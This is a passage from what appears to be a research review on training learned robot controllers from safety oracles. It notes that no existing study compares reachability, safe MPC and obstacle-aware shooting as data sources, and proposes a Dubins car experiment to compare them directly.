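No trial trains the same learner on examples from each of reachability, safe MPC and obstacle-aware shooting. Li et al. vary the cost inside one MPC expert. Ciftci et al. and Qiu et al. vary the disturbance while keeping the expert fixed, and Cao and Borrelli vary the training procedure while keeping the filter fixed. The check of MPPI against a grid comes closest to comparing oracles, but it measures only the direction of the disturbance and does not test policies trained with each version.

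Comparing success rates between papers does not fill this gap, because the robots, obstacles and experts all differ. A 7% collision rate for a robot with three state variables and a 19% rate for a walking robot provide no evidence about whether a grid or MPPI gives better training data.

The Dubins car would suit a direct comparison, because all three oracles can handle its three state variables and a grid can supply nearly exact labels to check them against. Each oracle would get the same maps and computing time, and the same network would be trained on the pairs each one produces. It would be useful to run the test once with each oracle generating its own states, so that differences in coverage affect the result, and once with all three labeling the same states, to isolate the effect of the actions. The racing results suggest that the first version would show larger differences.
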